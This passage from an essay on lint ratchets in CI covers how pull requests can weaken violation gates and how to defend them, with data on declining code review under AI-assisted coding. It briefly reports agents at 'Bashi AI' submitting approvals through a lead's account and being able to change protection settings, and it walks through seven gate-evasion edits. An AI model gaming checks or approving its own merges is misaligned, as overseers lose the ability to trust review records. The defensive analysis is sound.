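The next time somebody runs `ratchets check`, the tool loads both files and drops every disabled rule. It then runs the remaining rules, adds up the violations in each region and compares each total with its budget. It has no totals for `no-unwrap`, so it ignores those budgets, and the parser could contain 700 calls without failing the check. A check that *b′* ≤ *b* also passes, because the budgets in the file are still 15 and 7.

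Disabling a rule leaves its budgets in place, and `ratchets tighten` should not change them, because it also covers only enabled rules. When somebody turns the rule back on, the old limits apply again, and any calls added in the meantime show up as excess. A simple defence would be to make the check fail whenever the budget file contains entries for a rule that isn't running.

Other settings in `ratchets.toml` can shrink the count in the same way, including the patterns that select or exclude files and the list of languages to analyse. A custom rule replaces a built-in rule with the same name, so the folder of custom rules needs as much protection as the two files.

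Even if nobody changes these settings, the guarantee covers only what the rules describe. A function that charges a customer twice may not break any lint rule, so a codebase could go from 6,468 violations to none while the software got worse.

### Three places to keep the limit

ESLint, Perfetto and Ratchets all keep the limit in a file beside the code, which is the easiest option to set up. The check needs no server, so an agent can run it before pushing anything, and the version history records every change to the limit. However, somebody has to update the file after fixes, parallel changes to it conflict, and it can get large. One of Notion's developers wrote on Hacker News that the company's file had become "pretty ungainly" at more than 1 MB. The more serious problem is that the check reads its limit from the change being checked, which may have loosened it. To fix this, the check only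 has to read the target branch's copy of the file as well.

**Recomputing the limit from the target branch** removes the need for a file that stores it. The check counts violations on the target branch and again with the pull request applied, and fails if the second count is higher. Nobody has to edit a number after fixing something, which was the point of the Hacker News suggestion, and slack can't build up because the limit is always the target branch's current count. Upgrading the linter is also less trouble, because the extra violations it finds in old code raise both counts equally if the check uses the new version for both.

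The gate needs either a second run of the checker or somewhere to keep the count for each commit. Like Codecov's default check, it doesn't enforce earlier, lower counts. If an administrator forces through a change that adds 50 violations, the next pull request only has to match the higher count. The gate also has no number in which to record an approved exception, so the team has to record approvals elsewhere.

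An outside service can store the limit where no pull request can edit it, as Qodana's server does. The team has to run the service or pay for it, and every check needs a connection and an account. Increases to the limit don't appear in the pull request, so the service needs its own record of who changed what. When the service doesn't respond, the team has to either block every merge, which is annoying, or skip the check and lose the guarantee for merges made during the outage.

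An agent can also change the limit if its account has permission to do so, and at Bashi AI the agent's account could change the protection settings.

### One pull request with seven edits

An invented pull request shows how much the location of the limit matters. A shop wants to retire a function called `oldTax()`. A rule forbids calls to it, the code contains 20 calls, and the baseline is 20 for the whole project. Six of those calls are in the directory `src/reports`. Another rule forbids `any`. The pull request makes these edits:

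1. It adds a call to `oldTax()`.
2. It raises the baseline from 20 to 21.
3. It disables the rule against `any`.
4. It excludes `src/reports` from the gate.
5. It adds another call with a suppression directive above it.
6. It deletes an old call in `src/cart` and adds a new one in `src/checkout`.
7. It adds a call written in a form that the rule doesn't match.

In the table, "blocked" means the check fails. "Visible" means the check passes, but the pull request contains an obvious change to the gate, such as a new limit or a directive. "Unseen" means the check passes and the change looks like ordinary code, so a reviewer would have to know the rule and notice the problem unaided. Each rating applies to a single edit and assumes that the list of rules and exclusions is in the repository and that the check uses the pull request's version of it.

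| Edit | Limit in an editable file | Limit recomputed from the target branch | Limit on an outside service | Defensive measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a violation | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Require the check for every merge |
| Raises the baseline | Visible | Blocked, as there is no number to edit | Blocked | Reject a baseline looser than the target branch's |
| Disables a rule | Visible | Visible | Visible | Fail if a rule that ran on the target branch no longer runs |
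| Excludes a directory | Visible | Visible | Visible | Reject new exclusions unless a person approves them |
| Adds a suppression directive | Visible | Visible | Visible | Put a ratchet on directives too |
| Exchanges an old violation for a new one | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen | Compare individual violations, or check new lines |
| Rewrites a forbidden call | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen | Use a rule that works out which function the code calls |

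Moving the limit out of the editable file changes only one of the seven rows. A service that also stores the rules and exclusions would block edits to them too, but not the directive, the exchange or the rewritten call, because those are in the code.

The result changes when the edits arrive together. The code now contains 23 calls to `oldTax()`: the original 20, plus the plain new call, the one under the directive and the rewritten one. The gate counts only 15, because it no longer reads the 6 calls in `src/reports` and it misses the call under the directive and the rewritten one. That is below the limit in all three places, so the plain new call also passes, though the gate would have blocked it on its own. A two-sided check on the editable file would fail, but only because the count is below the baseline, and the author could make it pass by lowering the baseline to 15.

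The check would have caught this if it had measured the new code with the target branch's settings. It would then have read `src/reports` and counted 21 calls against a limit of 20.

But using the old settings only delays the problem. A pull request that only excludes `src/reports` adds no violations, so it passes under the old settings. Once it merges, its settings become the target branch's settings, and the next pull request can add calls in `src/reports` freely.

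The settings therefore need their own ratchet. The proof still works, because it relies only on this property: if *b*₂ ≤ *b*₁ and *b*₁ ≤ *b*₀, then *b*₂ ≤ *b*₀. A check can also require that every rule enabled on the target branch stays enabled and that every exclusion in the pull request is already on the target branch. By the same induction, the gate never loses a rule or gains an exclusion. As with the baseline, the team will need exceptions, for instance when somebody renames an excluded directory.

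A script can't always tell which of two settings is stricter. If somebody rewrites the pattern that a rule searches for, the new pattern might catch some calls the old one missed and miss others the old one caught. For edits like these, a team can require approval from a listed owner of the gate's files. Manji recommends listing only people, so that an agent's approval doesn't count.

Catching the two unseen edits requires better measurement. The Hacker News reader who found "add one, remove one" very common eventually stopped counting errors and used a tool that wrote a comment at each accepted error. Each comment held two short codes, one computed from the error message and the other from the structure of the line. If a new error replaced the old one, the codes no longer matched. The comments were long and ugly, but they worked as a ratchet immediately. The reader tried several times to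 move the records into one central file but gave up because ordinary restructuring kept breaking the references.

To catch rewritten calls, the same Notion developer recommends custom lint rules that parse the code over text searches, which are more brittle. Ratchets supports both. Spacing and line breaks don't affect a syntax rule, but it may still look for a particular name. A rule that works out which function the code calls is less likely to miss a call by accident. If the language allows it, the team can also make `oldTax()` inaccessible to new code, so new calls don't compile.

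### Does anyone look?

When the limit is in an editable file, the ratchet makes four of the seven edits visible but doesn't block them. Visibility helps only if reviewers look, and they now have more to review than they used to.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

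| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

About half of pull requests got a person's approval with no comment, both before and after. If the company treated pull requests that loosen a limit like all the others, about a third of those would merge without human review. But reviewers might pay more attention to them, and a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without commenting.

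The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, so the company saw no obvious increase in broken software. But He and colleagues point out that this measure misses maintainability problems, which are much of what lint ratchets are for. Loosening a limit breaks nothing on the day the change merges, so nobody has a reason to undo it. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and a public target, which may make it an extreme case.

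Reviewers elsewhere report similar pressure. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590. Among survey respondents who could compare with the time before AI-assisted coding, 47% said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, and 19% said they did so less often. Keeping up with the volume had become harder for 56% and easier for 22%. Only about 9% of invited developers responded, so people with strong feelings about review may be overrepresented.

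In Newman and colleagues' survey, 71% of respondents said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent. That is probably a good use of a reviewer's time, but it may make a changed digit in a baseline file easier to miss. Also, 49% said authors were more often unable to explain their changes, while 26% said this happened less often. One interviewee described asking authors why they had done something and hearing that "AI just did this and I left it like that." Even a reviewer who notices a higher limit may therefore not find out why it was raised.

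By contrast, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review in public GitHub projects fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same as for people's pull requests. They warn that such results can flip with reasonable changes to the method. The reviewer is often the developer who asked the agent to write the code. Agents' pull requests get more independent review than people's if that developer counts as independent, and less otherwise. For a loosened gate, it seems right not to count that developer, because a developer waiting for an agent to finish shares the agent's incentive to get the check to pass.

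A review record may not show whether a person took part. At Bashi AI, 71 of the 263 merges into the main branch from 3 October relied only on an approval that an agent session had submitted through the account of Manji, the technical lead. Manji had decided some of these personally and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which. GitHub recorded all 71 as ordinary approvals by Manji.

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, goes further, arguing that mandatory human review of agents' code is a dead end. He says people approve the code because it looks right and the tests pass, while the review queue grows as fast as the agents write. He would have other agents review routine changes and people review only the high-risk ones. He offers no new data, and he concedes that an agent reviewing a similar model's work may share its blind spots. A team that accepts his argument could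 still treat loosening a gate as high-risk and have a person review it, because a looser gate affects every later change.

The practical answer is to show people much less. A script that compares two numbers will always detect a raised baseline, while an AI reviewer might miss it. The script can list every loosened limit, disabled rule, new exclusion and new directive in plain words at the top of the pull request, and require a person's approval only when the list isn't empty. Ghaleb's 7.1% for CI files is a rough guide to how often approval might be needed. At Larson's 24 pull requests a day, that would be fewer than two a day, which one person could easily read. Directives could push the number much higher in a codebase where they are common, so a team might require approval only for those on security rules.

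Those approvals need to be unconditional. On 16 October, one of Bashi AI's engineers approved two pull requests "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and both merged without the fix. Similarly, if a reviewer approves a higher limit on the understanding that it will come down next week, the higher limit stays in force until someone lowers it. If the increase is meant to be temporary, the team can store an expiry date next to it and have the check fail after that date.
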